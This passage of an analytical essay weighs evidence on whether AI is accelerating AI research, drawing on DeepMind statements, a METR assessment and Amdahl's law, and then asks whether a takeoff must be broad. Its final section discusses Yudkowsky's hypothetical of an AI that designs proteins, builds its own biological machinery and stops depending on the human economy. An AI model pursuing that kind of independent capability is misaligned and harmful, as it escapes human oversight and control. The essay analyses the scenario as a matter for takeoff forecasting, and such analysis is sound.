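On 29 November, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems help researchers design models, choose settings, produce training data and find faults, and that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. But Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this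 process runs without people.

The two statements can both be true. Suppose AI tools let researchers do 30 per cent more, but the next improvement is 30 per cent harder to find. Progress would be steady, but it would have slowed without the tools, so they would still be a major factor in it. Frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, since a company can release several versions of one model. Three of the four models came out after Argon, so something may have changed. The October report is better evidence about the rate of progress because its purpose was to assess that rate, while an interview records one person's judgement.

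The strongest evidence of a speed-up concerns Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of the company by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

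Mowshowitz writes that simple extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. A doubled pace doesn't establish that, because it doesn't show whether r is above 1. By Amdahl's law, the pace would also double, and then stop rising, if AI made half the work almost instant and left the other half as slow as before. METR's finding that no bottleneck had appeared counts against this, but such a bottleneck might become obvious only after AI had taken over most of the work it can speed up. The clearest test will be whether the speed-up keeps growing as the models improve.

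Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that tests of AI ability may not reflect how much of their research companies have automated. They propose tracking the effects of automation directly, including whether AI speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. METR's assessment comes closer to this than a benchmark does, but it covers only one company, and Google's own report on a similar question found no significant acceleration.

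AI probably now speeds up AI research at some leading companies, though it isn't clear that the speedup has begun to compound. There is much less evidence about whether the resulting gains are general, which is the other half of the takeoff argument. Faster progress on an overall measure of ability may come from training models on more subjects, and such a measure can rise quickly while some abilities lag far behind.

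### Whether a takeoff has to be broad

An AI system may not need superhuman ability at everything to change the world very quickly. Chollet argued that software will always be one part of a larger economy, which limits how useful it can be. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a system that could design a protein for any job. Such a system might build its own biological machinery and then no longer need most of what the human economy produces, even if it were mediocre at law, teaching and selling houses.

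Yudkowsky's example requires gains in AI research to carry over to only one or two other fields, which is a much weaker assumption than transfer to everything. But protein design is one of the fields where a system has to learn what works by experiment. A design that looks right on a computer can fail in a living cell, so a system building machinery from proteins would need laboratories, materials and many rounds of tests. Better predictions would reduce the number of tests, perhaps greatly, but the example assumes that the system has already solved protein design and doesn't show how long that would take.

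A narrow takeoff could therefore still be fast and dangerous. Its speed would depend less on the system's general intelligence than on how soon it could get reliable results in the fields that mattered most.
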